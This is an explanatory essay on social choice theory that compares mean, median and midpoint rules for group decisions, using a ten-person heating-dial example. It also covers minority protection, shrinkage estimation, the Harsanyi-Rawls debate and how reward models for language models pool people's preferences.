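# Using a group's average as the target: majority weight and minority protection in collective decisions

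## What does it mean to aim at a group's average?

When a group has to share one outcome, such as an office temperature or a town budget, someone must combine its members' different wishes into a single number or plan. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Its basic object is a rule, a fixed procedure that turns what each person reports into one outcome. The simplest rule for numbers is the arithmetic mean. The group adds up what everyone wants, divides by the number of people, and aims at the result.

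Researchers disagree about how good a target the average is. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) first consider using the mean to combine citizens' budget proposals, but immediately reject it because a voter can shift it by exaggerating. In *Settling the Score*, Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023) compared eight rules for dividing a shared resource and found that the plain average did better on fairness than any of the others. They can both be right, because a rule can treat honest voters fairly and still reward anyone who exaggerates.

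Suppose ten people share a setting that can be anywhere from 0 to 100, such as a heating dial or the percentage of a common budget that goes to one of two projects. Seven of them want 20 and three want 80.

A person's ideal point is the outcome they like best, so this group has seven ideal points at 20 and three at 80. The further the outcome is from someone's ideal point, in either direction, the worse it is for them. A report is sincere if it equals the person's true ideal point, and for now all ten reports are sincere. The group target is the single outcome that a rule computes from everyone's ideal points and the group then pursues. Some system designers speak of the group's intent instead. *Social Co-OS* (2021), for instance, describes a system that obtains a "group intention" by aggregating individual preferences. The system asks people repeated either-or questions and places each person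 as a point in a triangle between social, environmental and economic value. The triangle can also show a majority cluster and a minority cluster separately, which a single target cannot do.

### Three rules for one setting

The average rule takes the arithmetic mean of the reports, here (7 × 20 + 3 × 80) / 10 = 38. The median rule orders the reports from lowest to highest and takes the middle one. With ten reports, the usual convention is to average the middle two, the fifth and sixth; both are 20, so the median is 20. The midpoint rule takes the point halfway between the lowest and highest reports, here 50.

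| Rule | Target | Distance from the seven | Distance from the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 38 | 18 | 42 |
| Median | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Midpoint | 50 | 30 | 30 |

The median gives the smallest possible total distance, 180 points over the ten people, compared with 252 for the average and 300 for the midpoint. The midpoint minimizes the largest individual distance, so on a line it coincides with what Elkind and colleagues call the egalitarian rule. The average sits where the total distances on the two sides are equal, and it minimizes neither the total distance nor the largest individual distance.

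The three rules respond differently when the split in the group changes. If one of the seven switches to 80, leaving six against four, the average rises to 44, while the median stays at 20 and the midpoint at 50. At five against five, all three rules give 50. If one more person switches to 80, the average rises to 56 and the median to 80. If only one person had wanted 80, the average would have been 26, the median 20 and the midpoint 50. Each person who switches moves the average by the same amount, but the median changes only near an even split, and the midpoint doesn't change as long as someone remains at each end.

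### Who can fix the outcome

A rule is majority-dominated if a united group of more than half can determine the outcome whatever the others report. On a line, the median rule is majority-dominated. When seven of ten people report 20, their reports are next to one another in sorted order and always include the fifth and sixth, so the median is 20 whatever the other three report. The same is true for a group of any size, because a block that fills more than half of a row must cover its middle. This is also why the median matches majority voting. In a vote between 20 and any other setting, at least seven of the ten would choose 20.

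Freeman and colleagues give a starker example. A hundred voters want the whole budget to go to one option, and ninety-nine want it all to go to another. The rule that maximises total welfare, which with two options is the median, gives the whole budget to the hundred voters' option. The mean splits it almost evenly. If one of the hundred changed sides, the median would move the whole budget to the other option, while the mean would shift by about half a percentage point.

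When everyone reports sincerely, the majority cannot set the average alone. The seven contribute 140 to the sum and the other three contribute anything from 0 to 300, depending on what they want, so the target can land anywhere between 14 and 44. (Exaggerated reports complicate this, since overstating a wish pulls the mean further.) But each person has a tenth of the influence, so the seven together have seven tenths of it, and the target lies nearer to what they want. It is fair to call 38 a compromise, though it is less than halfway from what the seven want to what the three want.

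A rule is minority-protecting if it guarantees a united minority a limit on its loss or a share of influence. A rule can provide one guarantee without the other. The midpoint rule limits everyone's loss, since nobody's ideal point can lie more than 50 from a target halfway between the extremes, but it ignores how many people hold each position. *Nash Welfare and Facility Location* (2023), a paper on where to place one shared facility along a line, uses a standard that takes those numbers into account. The line runs from 0 to 1, and a person's utility is 1 minus the distance to the facility. If *k* people out of *n* want exactly the same spot, each of them should get a utility of at least *k*/*n*. If nine people in a group of ten are at 0 and the tenth is at 1, the midpoint rule places the facility at 1/2, which gives the nine a utility of 0.5 when the standard requires 0.9. The median also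 fails the standard, because it can leave somebody with no utility.

The average meets this standard, again assuming sincere reports. The other *n* − *k* people can move the mean away from the group's position by at most (*n* − *k*)/*n* of the line, which leaves the group a utility of at least *k*/*n*. This protection is fairly weak. For three people out of ten, the target will never be more than 70 points away, and in the running example even the median, at 60, is within that distance. The median breaks the standard only when the two camps are further apart, for example with seven people at 0 and three at 100.

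The average looks like a better target for a budget than for a dial. In *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026) use a requirement called single-minded proportionality, under which a rule must return the average of the votes when each voter wants the entire budget to go to a single option. They describe the requirement as weak, since it applies only when everybody's wishes are that extreme. If seven people want all the money for one school and three want it all for another, the money splits 70 to 30. The three people get three tenths of the money for exactly the school they chose, whereas a dial at 38 gives nobody the setting they asked for.

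### Who counts as a minority

The three are a minority because they are few and want something far from what the rest want. They don't need to share a religion, a language or an income. Someone from a small ethnic group who wants 20 is in the majority for this decision.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, also define a minority by what its members want, as a group whose ideal points all lie on one side of the median. They admit that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and add that in practice the members should be far enough from the median to be truly unhappy with a majority decision. In their definition, switching from majority voting to averaging protects a minority if it brings the outcome closer to the ideal point of the minority's own median member. This compares two rules in one situation and does not guarantee any limit on how much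 the minority can lose.

Losing out in a single decision is an ordinary part of belonging to a group. If the same ten people also have to agree on the lighting and the closing time, and the three who lose on the heating are in the majority on those questions, the losses are spread around. A persistent minority consists of people who are on the smaller side in decision after decision. Social identity is one reason the same people keep ending up together. Renault and Trannoy give the example of Northern Ireland, where Catholics and Protestants tended to oppose each other on every issue. In such cases, a rule that seems tolerable for one decision may disadvantage the same people each time.

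### Where people average what they want

Renault and Trannoy (2003) described how households in the Canadian provinces of Ontario and Saskatchewan could direct their property taxes to either of two school systems. The overall split was therefore an average of the households' choices, weighted by their shares of the tax. A service that has to recommend one film to a family can average the members' predicted ratings for each film and suggest the one with the highest average. Developers who train a language model on many people's comparisons of its answers commonly fit one score to all the comparisons, so that the preferences are, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) puts it, "averaged into one single reward model".

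"Averaged" is a loose word for that last case, because the standard training method doesn't compute a mean of ideal points. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a theorem about the method under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a score free to take any value for each answer. The learned score then ranks answers as a Borda count would. In this setting, that old voting rule ranks each answer by how often a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Like the average rule, the method combines many people's preferences into one target.

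### Wanting and estimating

An older and more famous use of group averages is easy to confuse with this one. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) examined 787 entries from a competition at a Plymouth cattle show, where people paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The median guess was 1,207 lb, and the true weight was 1,198 lb. The mean, by a later calculation, was about 1,197 lb.

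Guesses of an ox's weight can be checked by weighing the ox. When enough people guess independently, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. A guess far from the rest is probably a poor one, which is a good reason to discount it. Galton (1907) reasoned this way in a reply to a correspondent, where he took the "abnormally wide vagaries of judgment" at the two ends of the range as one sign that many competitors were not experts.

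The ten people are reporting what they want, not estimating a true setting, so the three who want 80 have not misjudged anything. A wish far from the others is no evidence of carelessness. Trimming the three reports as outliers would remove the disagreement that the group has to settle.

Galton gave two reasons for favouring the median, and only the first applies fully to questions about what people want. It is that a majority considers any other figure too high or too low. This doesn't depend on there being a true value, so it still applies when seven of the ten find 38 too high. His second reason was that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a complaint quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of the *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. The book records that he had in mind a jury assessing damages or a committee deciding on a sum of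 money. The objection is serious if the extreme juror is being unreasonable. If three people in ten simply like a warm room, there is no crankiness to guard against, and the remaining worry is that people might exaggerate. Galton's own cases probably involve both estimates and preferences, since a committee that votes on a sum is partly estimating what something will cost and partly saying how much it cares.

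Theorists usually treat dividing a resource by preference and pooling probabilistic beliefs, such as weather forecasts, as separate problems. Elkind and colleagues make this distinction. A good rule for pooling beliefs has to preserve their statistical properties, so it must meet different requirements from a rule for dividing a resource.

In language model training, it is harder to separate estimating a shared truth from deciding between people who disagree. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard methods treat the people who compare answers as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one common truth, as if they were all guessing the weight of an ox. These methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. But where people disagree because their values differ, fitting one score to all of them also decides between them, using a rule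 that the developers may not have realized they were choosing.

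## Why does the average leave some people far from what they want?

When people disagree because they want different things, no single target can suit all of them. The choice of rule determines who ends up away from their ideal point, and by how much. In the running example, the average is 18 points from what the seven people want and 42 points from what the three want. A short calculation explains both distances and shows why the smaller camp is always farther from the average.

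### What the average minimises

Take any target *t* and measure how far each person's ideal point lies from it. Then square each distance and add up the results:

S(*t*) = (*x*₁ − *t*)² + (*x*₂ − *t*)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *t*)²

The slope of this sum is −2 times the total of the differences, (*x*₁ − *t*) + … + (*x*ₙ − *t*). The slope is zero when the differences above the target cancel those below it. Then *nt* equals the sum of the ideal points, so *t* is their mean. Moving the target *c* points from the mean in either direction adds *nc*² to the sum of squares, so the sum is lowest at the mean.

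For the ten people, the sum of squared distances is 7 × 18² + 3 × 42² = 7,560 at the average of 38, compared with 9,000 at the midpoint of 50 and 10,800 at the median of 20.

Squaring draws the target away from the larger camp. If the setting starts at 20 and goes up by one point, each of the seven loses 1, while each of the three gains 60² − 59² = 119. The trade gets less one-sided as the setting rises. At 38, one more point would cost the seven 259 in total and save the three only 249, so the climb stops there. (Whether harm really grows with the square of distance is open to dispute.)

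*The Dimensions of Consensus* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2018) studies voters whose losses grow this way, such as legislators setting the budgets for education and defence. The outcome with the smallest total loss is the mean of the ideal points on each issue, and the remaining loss per person is their variance. For the ten people the variance is 756, and no target can bring the average squared distance below that, so part of the loss comes from the disagreement itself. A majority vote on each issue gives the median instead. By a classical inequality, the loss is then at most twice as large, and in the running example it is 43% larger.

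### Two camps and a lone dissenter

Suppose a majority wants the setting *a*, and a minority that makes up a share α of the group wants *a* + *d*. The mean is (1 − α)*a* + α(*a* + *d*) = *a* + α*d*, which is α*d* from what the majority wants and (1 − α)*d* from what the minority wants. With α = 0.3 and *d* = 60, these distances are 18 and 42.

Each camp's distances from the average add up to 126 points, but the smaller camp has only three people, so each of them is farther from it. Those three account for 5,292 of the 7,560 total when the distances are squared, or 70%. In general, a minority with a share α of the people accounts for a share 1 − α of the total squared distance.

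These formulas don't depend on the size of the group. Thirty people in a hundred would also be 42 points away, and so would three million in ten million. A minority gets closer to the target only by becoming a larger share of the group.

For a lone dissenter, α is 1/*n*, so the average is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the gap away from what they want. With the same gap of 60, that distance is 54 points in a group of ten, 59.4 in a group of a hundred and 59.94 in a group of a thousand. Under the median, it is 60 in all three groups. The average is better for a minority than the median, but only by α*d*, which is close to zero for one person in a large group.

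### Why statisticians complain of the opposite

The usual statistical objection to the mean is that outliers move it too much. *Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2009) compares the mean with the median in film recommenders that predict a user's rating from those of the 20 most similar users. When the ratings were combined by a weighted mean, about 10% of the recommended films were among the user's own favourites, compared with 31% for a weighted median. Some of that gain came from breaking ties in favour of films with many ratings; with a different tie-break, the median's figure fell to 23%. Garcin and colleagues attributed the mean's worse result to its sensitivity to outliers.

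Outliers can have too much influence on the mean and still be the people it serves worst. For example, suppose nine people want 20 and the tenth person's ideal point varies.

| Tenth person's ideal point | Average | Shift caused by the tenth person | Distance still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 1 | 9 |
| 80 | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| 100 | 28 | 8 | 72 |

The median is 20 in every row of the table. The average moves further as the tenth person's number gets further from 20, but only ever by a tenth of the gap. The statistician and the dissenter disagree about whether the 80 is a mistake. If it is a typing error, it makes the target 6 points too high, but if the tenth person really does want 80, the same target is 54 points too low for them.

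Statisticians worry that one extreme report can distort an average, and this risk is greatest when the group is small and the scale has no limits. If a jury averages its members' proposed awards, one juror can raise the result as high as they like by naming an enormous sum. But on a scale from 0 to 100, one person in a group of ten can change the average by at most 10 points.

The *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* records that Galton, in his letter "One Vote, One Value", wanted every juror or committee member to have equal authority. Equal authority can reasonably mean two things. Under the average, everyone has the same weight, so a person who is twice as far away pulls the result twice as hard, and Galton disliked cranks having this influence. Under the median, a report counts only for the side of the middle it falls on, however far away it is.

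### A setting that nobody asked for

Nobody in the group of ten wants the mean, 38, because the mean of two tight clusters usually falls in the gap between them.

On a heating dial, this matters less than it sounds. Lowering the setting from 38 would be worse for the three and raising it would be worse for the seven, so no change would suit everyone. The same is true of every setting from 20 to 80. 38 is a tolerable compromise because a setting partway between two wishes partly satisfies both sides.

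With some choices, the average is worse than the options it lies between. If seven people can only meet at nine in the morning and three only at five in the afternoon, the average is 11:24, when nobody can come. The group would do better to pick one of the two times or to alternate.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example from language models. One user prefers a formal reply, another prefers a casual one, and a developer fits a single score to both users' preferences. The two replies end up with about the same score, which satisfies neither user. This differs slightly from the 11:24 meeting, because equal scores don't favor a half-formal reply. They leave the model with no basis for choosing between the two replies, so one user may get what they want by luck.

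### Three meanings of "pulled to the centre"

People who say that averaging pulls them to the centre can mean three different things. The outcome may be central while their own wish stays the same. Only this has happened so far, since the three still want 80 and get 38. Or a system that has to guess what they want may place their wish closer to the group's mean than it really is. Or they may come to want something more central themselves.

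These need different remedies. Better data about the three would correct a wrong guess about them, but it would not change a target of 38 that is already based on their true wishes.

### When a system blends a person with the group

A system often has to infer ideal points from behaviour. Suppose it records where each person turns the dial when they are alone in the room. Each reading is the person's ideal point plus some noise, because on one day they wear a thick jumper and on another they have just come in from the cold. A single reading is a poor guide. What the rest of the group wants is also evidence, since most people are not far from the others, so statisticians blend the two:

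estimate = (1 − λ) × the person's own average + λ × the group mean

The weight λ on the group mean lies between 0 and 1. If a person's own readings average 80 and the group mean is 38, the estimate is 80 − 42λ.

The best λ depends on how noisy the readings are and how much people truly differ. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in one reading and τ² the variance of the true ideal points around the group mean. After *k* readings, the noise in a person's own average has variance σ²/*k*. The expected squared error of the blend, taken over the whole population, is

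(1 − λ)² σ²/*k* + λ² τ²

The left term is the noise that remains, and the right term is the error from treating people as more typical than they are. Setting the slope to zero gives λ = σ² / (σ² + *k*τ²). If σ² is four times τ², λ is 4/(4 + *k*).

| Readings (*k*) | Best λ | Estimate for the person at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 46.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 59 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 71.6 |

(The ratio of four makes the numbers easy. Ten people who disagree as much as these would need less blending, because readings on a scale of 0 to 100 could hardly be that noisy.)

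The formula shifts nearly all the weight to the person's own data as readings accumulate. If a designer fixes λ at 0.5 instead, the noise still averages out, but the estimate settles at 59, which is 21 points too low, however many readings are added. A system that keeps only each person's four latest readings has the same bias, even though 0.5 is the right weight for four readings.

Blending can leave the group target unchanged. If λ is the same for everyone, the estimates for the seven rise by 18λ each and those for the three fall by 42λ each. These changes cancel, so the average stays at 38. But the system will underestimate how unhappy the three are. At λ = 0.8, it places them at 46.4, only 8.4 points from the target, when they are 42 points away. Anyone who used those estimates to check whether the target was fair to the minority would find little wrong.

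The target moves toward the majority if the system has less data on the minority. Suppose it has 16 readings for each of the seven people in the majority and one for each of the three in the minority, and every reading happens to match that person's ideal point. The system then estimates 23.6 for each majority member and 46.4 for each minority member, and the average across all ten is 30.4 instead of 38.

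### How much blending costs unusual people

The best λ is best for the population as a whole, but blending increases an individual's expected squared error whenever their squared distance from the group mean exceeds σ²/*k* + 2τ². For someone three standard deviations from the mean, with four readings and the same noise as in the table, the expected squared error is two and a half times what it would be if the system used only their own data. Statisticians call this the Clemente problem, after the baseball player Roberto Clemente. He was batting .400 early in the 1970 season, and a well-known application of the method estimated his true ability at .294.

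One remedy is a limited-translation estimator, which caps how far the blend may move any single estimate. Ghosh et al. (2009) report that such estimators do only a little worse than ordinary blending for people near the mean and much better for people far from it. That tradeoff looks good for anyone who cares about minorities. When a group splits into two camps, the mean is a poor target, and the system can instead blend each estimate towards the likelier camp. If people are known to cluster around 20 and 80, a reading of 70 most likely comes from someone who wants 80, so the estimate should go up.

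Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the same weighting formula to people who rate language models' answers, using PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Some raters use all of the 0–100 scale and others only part of it, so Raj estimated how a model's score for an answer translates into each person's rating, for 1,394 raters. The typical error was 25.5 points with one translation for everybody, 23.7 with a separate translation for each rater, and 23.3 with a blend of the two. The blend helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. Raj warns that it pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the mean. If those people come disproportionately from underrepresented populations, the distortion affects those populations more. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where rare extremes matter.

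Raj blends how people use a rating scale, which is not the same as what they want. Somebody who gives every answer ten points less than another rater may still rank the answers identically. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked at preferences more directly. They split the score that predicts each user's choices between answers into a part that all users share and a personal deviation, with a penalty that pulls the deviation towards zero. The personal part did not reliably improve predictions on PRISM or on a second dataset, Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, where their 200 users had a median of 225 comparisons each, deleting the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Removing the penalty made no difference either.

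The method can detect personal tastes when they are strong. On artificial users with opposed preferences, a user's own score predicted 91% of choices, while a shared score predicted 52%. When Eldagla and colleagues planted a personal signal in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. These results don't rule out weaker preferences, or preferences that the data encode in some other way.

On these datasets, treating users as typical caused no measurable loss of accuracy, which is evidence against assuming that every system that does so misjudges many of its users. The result is weaker evidence about a small minority, because accuracy pooled over all users would barely change if a handful of them were badly served.

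### When people themselves converge

In the remaining case, people's wishes change. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of this, in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. In *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions*, Lorenz and Neumann (2018) name DeGroot, Lehrer and Wagner as pioneers in studying when such averaging leads to consensus.

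Suppose that in each round all ten people move halfway to the group's current mean. After one round, the three want 59 and the seven want 29. After five rounds, the two camps are less than two points apart, on either side of 38. If they really have changed their minds, a target of 38 is now close to what everyone wants.

One round of this gives the same numbers as blending the estimates with λ = 0.5, so logged estimates of 59 and 29 could mean either that the group was coming to agree or that the system was discounting what people wanted.

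Consensus in this model need not be a fair compromise, because the final opinion depends on who listens to whom. If the seven listen only to one another while the three listen to everybody, the seven stay at 20 and the three gradually move down to 20 as well. Everyone then agrees on the setting that a majority vote would have chosen at the start.

The group may also never agree. Lorenz and Neumann describe models of bounded confidence, in which people give weight only to opinions close enough to their own. Simulations of these models can end in separate clusters, each with its own local consensus. If nobody in the group of ten listens to anyone more than 50 points away, the two camps never influence each other and stay at 20 and 80.

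Real discussion sometimes moderates people's views and sometimes polarises them, according to the studies that Lorenz and Neumann review. When views do move closer, they usually do so on questions of fact and much less often on questions of value. Participants in organised deliberations do change their opinions, but rarely on the most salient topics. A group that picks 38 in the hope that the three will come to accept it is therefore probably too optimistic, especially if the setting matters to them. While they still want 80, they are 42 points away from it each time the group uses 38.

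## What does social choice theory say for and against the average?

Under the average, the three people who want 80 end up furthest from what they want. That alone doesn't make it a bad rule, because any setting will disappoint somebody. The group has to decide how to weigh one person's disappointment against another's, and social choice theorists have approached this in two ways. Some combine the effects on everyone and look for the best overall outcome. Others start from requirements that a reasonable rule should meet, called axioms, and work out which rules meet them. For both approaches, this section assumes that all ten people report sincerely.

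### Each rule wins on its own measure

| Rule | Target | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 180 | 10,800 | 60 |
| Average | 38 | 252 | 7,560 | 42 |
| Midpoint | 50 | 300 | 9,000 | 30 |

Each rule comes first in one column, so the group can't pick a rule from this table until it has decided which column matters. Each column reflects a different view of harm. If total distance matters, one person 60 points away counts the same as sixty people each one point away. Squaring makes 60 points four times as bad as 30. The last column counts only the person who does worst.

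The average is the only rule that never comes last in a column, which is somewhat reassuring for a group that can't agree on a measure. But any setting between 20 and 50 would also avoid last place against the median and the midpoint, so this is a weak reason to choose 38 in particular.

### From the median to the midpoint

All three rules belong to a family that raises each person's distance from the target to a power *p* and chooses the target with the smallest total. A power of 1 gives the median and a power of 2 gives the mean. As *p* grows, the largest distances dominate the total and the target approaches the midpoint.

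For the ten people and any *p* above 1, the total is smallest when

7(*t* − 20)^(*p*−1) = 3(80 − *t*)^(*p*−1)

With *p* = 3, the target's distance from the seven is √(3/7), or about 0.65, times its distance from the three. The two distances add up to 60, so they are 23.7 and 36.3, and the target is 43.7.

| Power *p* | Target | Distance from the seven | Distance from the three |
|---|---|---|---|
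| 1 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 29.3 | 9.3 | 50.7 |
| 2 | 38 | 18 | 42 |
| 3 | 43.7 | 23.7 | 36.3 |
| 10 | 48.6 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Towards infinity | 50 | 30 | 30 |

The choice of *p* matters even more to a lone dissenter. If nine people want 20 and one wants 80, the dissenter moves the mean 6 points from 20 and the target for *p* = 3 15 points. With one dissenter in a group of a hundred, the shifts are 0.6 and 5.5 points. Only the midpoint's shift stays the same, at 30 points, however large the group is.

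There is no mathematical reason why the power must be 2. A person who is twice as far from a comfortable temperature may be twice as unhappy, or four times, or eight, and these assumptions lead to different targets. Engineers face the same choice when they decide how to penalise a model's errors. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe these penalties, called loss functions, as implicit aggregation rules.

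### Adding up utilities

Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up each person's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for that person. The economist John Harsanyi gave this view its best-known mathematical support in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), where he derived a group's welfare as a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

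The theorem assumes that each member, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles by the average utility of their possible results, weighted by probability. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The dial example shows why rules based only on the worst-off person break these assumptions. Suppose each person's loss is their distance from the setting, and the group can either fix the dial at 50 or toss a coin between 20 and 80. Each of the ten people expects to be 30 points away under both options, so everyone is indifferent. The expected total is 300 points in both cases, so a group that adds up losses is indifferent too. A group that minimizes the largest distance counts 30 for the fixed setting and 60 for the coin toss, because somebody will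 be 60 points away however the coin lands. It therefore prefers the fixed setting, even though every member is indifferent.

The group could instead judge each option by the largest expected loss any member faces, which is 30 under both options. But then it would rate the coin toss above a fixed 20 and above a fixed 80, each of which leaves somebody 60 points away. This violates expected utility theory, because a gamble can't be better than all of its possible results.

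Someone who cares about the worst off can accept this conflict and reject the assumptions. The coin toss guarantees that one side will lose badly. A group may have good reason to avoid that even if each member, thinking only of their own chances, is indifferent.

Harsanyi's theorem concerns adding up people's utilities, not averaging the settings they want, so it supports the average rule only under certain assumptions about utility. Total utility is highest at the average if each person's loss grows with the square of the distance from their preferred setting, at the same rate for everybody. If losses instead grow in proportion to distance, total utility is highest at the median. A utilitarian could therefore favour 38 or 20, depending on how people experience being far from what they want.

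Harsanyi's second argument is based on what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. The philosopher John Rawls later made a version of this thought experiment famous as the original position. In Harsanyi's version, the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, so here they have a 70% chance of wanting 20 and a 30% chance of wanting 80. Their expected distance from the setting they want is 18 points if the dial is at 20, 25.2 at 38 and 30 at 50. Someone who wants to minimise expected distance picks 20. Someone who is especially averse to large distances picks a higher setting. If their aversion grows with the square of distance, they pick 38, the average.

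A group could use gambles to learn how quickly its members' losses grow. It could offer one of the three a choice between a fixed setting of 50 and a coin toss between 20 and 80. If that person's loss equals the distance from their preferred setting, they won't care which they get. If it equals the square of the distance, they will take the fixed setting, because its loss is 900 and the coin toss has an expected loss of 1,800. Kenneth Arrow and Rawls both objected that such choices reveal only people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reports the objection but doesn't accept it. The objection has some force here, since a person who enjoys a gamble doesn't suffer less in a cold room.

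### Priority for the worst off

Rawls's difference principle judges a society's institutions by how well they serve its least advantaged members. One argument for it combines the original position with the maximin rule, which compares options by their worst possible result. Someone setting the dial by this rule would minimize the largest distance and so choose 50, the midpoint.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that nobody could live by the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago that you can take only if you fly out. Because the plane could crash and kill you, the rule requires you to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. You could never cross a street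 either. Harsanyi thought the underlying mistake was to let a very unlikely event decide everything.

Harsanyi made a similar objection about fairness between people. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. He argued that the difference principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer, because that patient is worse off. He found it even more disturbing that the principle gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, since a slight benefit to that person would outweigh any loss to others, however many there were.

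The midpoint has this fault too. If 999 people want 20 and one wants 80, the midpoint is 50. Compared with a setting of 20, each of the 999 loses 30 points and one person gains 30. If that person wants 100 instead, the midpoint rises to 60, while the average rises only from 20.06 to 20.08. Even in the group of ten, if one of the three wants 100 instead of 80, the midpoint moves by 10 points, the average by 2 and the median not at all.

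Rawls's supporters have a good reply to the Chicago example. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things", and he sets out to defend the standard of fairness without relying on the choice rule. A person can think that society should give priority to its poorest members and still accept the risk of flying.

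Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, likewise traces the disagreement to different moral ideals, not simply to an error in decision theory by either side. Harsanyi gives the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, which expresses an ideal of impersonality. Rawls leaves out probabilities to express autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. On this reading, a proof that maximin is a poor way to gamble doesn't settle which ideal the group should adopt.

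This reply doesn't answer the example of the two patients, which is about fairness. A Rawlsian can say instead that the difference principle is a standard for a society's institutions, not a guide for doctors. Rawls warned that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, which is probably true of every theory. Harsanyi agreed that the two theories usually recommend much the same thing, but he thought a counterexample to a theory's most basic principle was more serious than one to a minor detail.

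If the difference principle applies only to institutions, it gives little support to the midpoint on a heating dial. In his later work, Rawls measured how badly off people are by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, not by how far a setting is from the one they want. The person who is unhappiest with the heating may be the richest in the room. A group that worries about large losses can raise *p* from 2 to 3, which moves the target to 43.7 without giving one person absolute priority.

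### Multiplying utilities

A third approach multiplies people's utilities together and picks the outcome with the largest product, known as Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash. The product is zero if anyone's utility is zero, so the rule avoids leaving a person with nothing. Unlike maximin, it also responds to how many people are on each side.

*Distribution Aggregation via Continuous Thiele's Rules* (Wagner and Meir, 2024) applied it to budgets, measuring each person's utility by the overlap between their preferred budget and the one adopted. A dial can represent a budget split between two projects, in which case the overlap is 100 minus the distance between a person's preferred setting and the target. At any target *t* from 20 to 80, each of the seven has a utility of 120 − *t* and each of the three has *t* + 20. The product of the ten utilities is largest when 7/(120 − *t*)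 = 3/(*t* + 20), which gives *t* = 22.

This is barely above the median because of where the scale puts zero. On Wagner and Meir's scale, the three still have a utility of 40 when the dial is at 20, so the product stays well above zero. If the same ten people have the same wishes, but each side assigns zero utility to its opponents' ideal point, the seven have a utility of 80 − *t* and the three have *t* − 20. The product is then largest at 38, which is also the average.

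The two rules agree more generally when everybody wants the whole budget for one of two projects. Wagner and Meir arranged their rules by a number λ, which measures aversion to inequality. The rule approaches maximising total satisfaction as λ approaches zero, maximises the product at λ = 1, and approaches maximin as λ grows. When seven people back one school and three back another, the ratio of the schools' shares is (7/3)^(1/λ), which gives an 84–16 split for λ = 0.5, 70–30 for λ = 1 and 60–40 for λ = 2.

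In this two-project case, Wagner and Meir's family is the same as the power family, with λ = *p* − 1. The average (*p* = 2) corresponds to the product, which Wagner and Meir call an "exact balance" between total welfare and concern for the worst off. This is a better argument for *p* = 2 than convenience, but it applies only to people who want all or nothing.

### Comparing one person with another

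Each of these approaches needs a way to compare people. Harsanyi explains that a sum of utilities requires a common unit for gains and losses. We use one informally when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. Maximin requires comparing how well off people are overall. The product needs a zero for each person but no common unit, since tripling one person's utilities triples the product for every option and leaves the options' ranking unchanged.

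Suppose the seven sit in a draughty corner, and the draught bothers each of them as much as being 20 points from their ideal setting, regardless of the actual setting. The setting that is best for the worst-off person then drops from 50 to 40. The target that minimises the sum of losses does not change, because the draught adds the same amount to the total at every setting.

The plain average assumes that each point of distance from their wish matters equally to everyone. If the three people at 80 care three times as much as the seven at 20, each of their reports should count three times, and the weighted mean is (7 × 20 + 9 × 80) / 16 = 53.75. That target is 33.75 points from the seven and 26.25 from the three.

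| What the group minimises or maximises | Target if all care equally | Target if the three care three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total distance | 20 | 80 |
| Smallest total squared distance | 38 | 53.75 |
| Smallest largest distance | 50 | 65 |
| Largest product, with each side's zero at the other's ideal | 38 | 38 |

The first row changes the most because nine units of weight outweigh seven. The tipping point is a weight of 7/3. If the true weight is 2 and the group estimates it at 3, a rule based on total distance will pick 80 instead of 20, while the weighted mean will shift only from 47.7 to 53.75. Estimates of how much other people care are bound to be rough, so this smaller shift is an advantage of the mean, whether or not squared distance is the right measure of harm.

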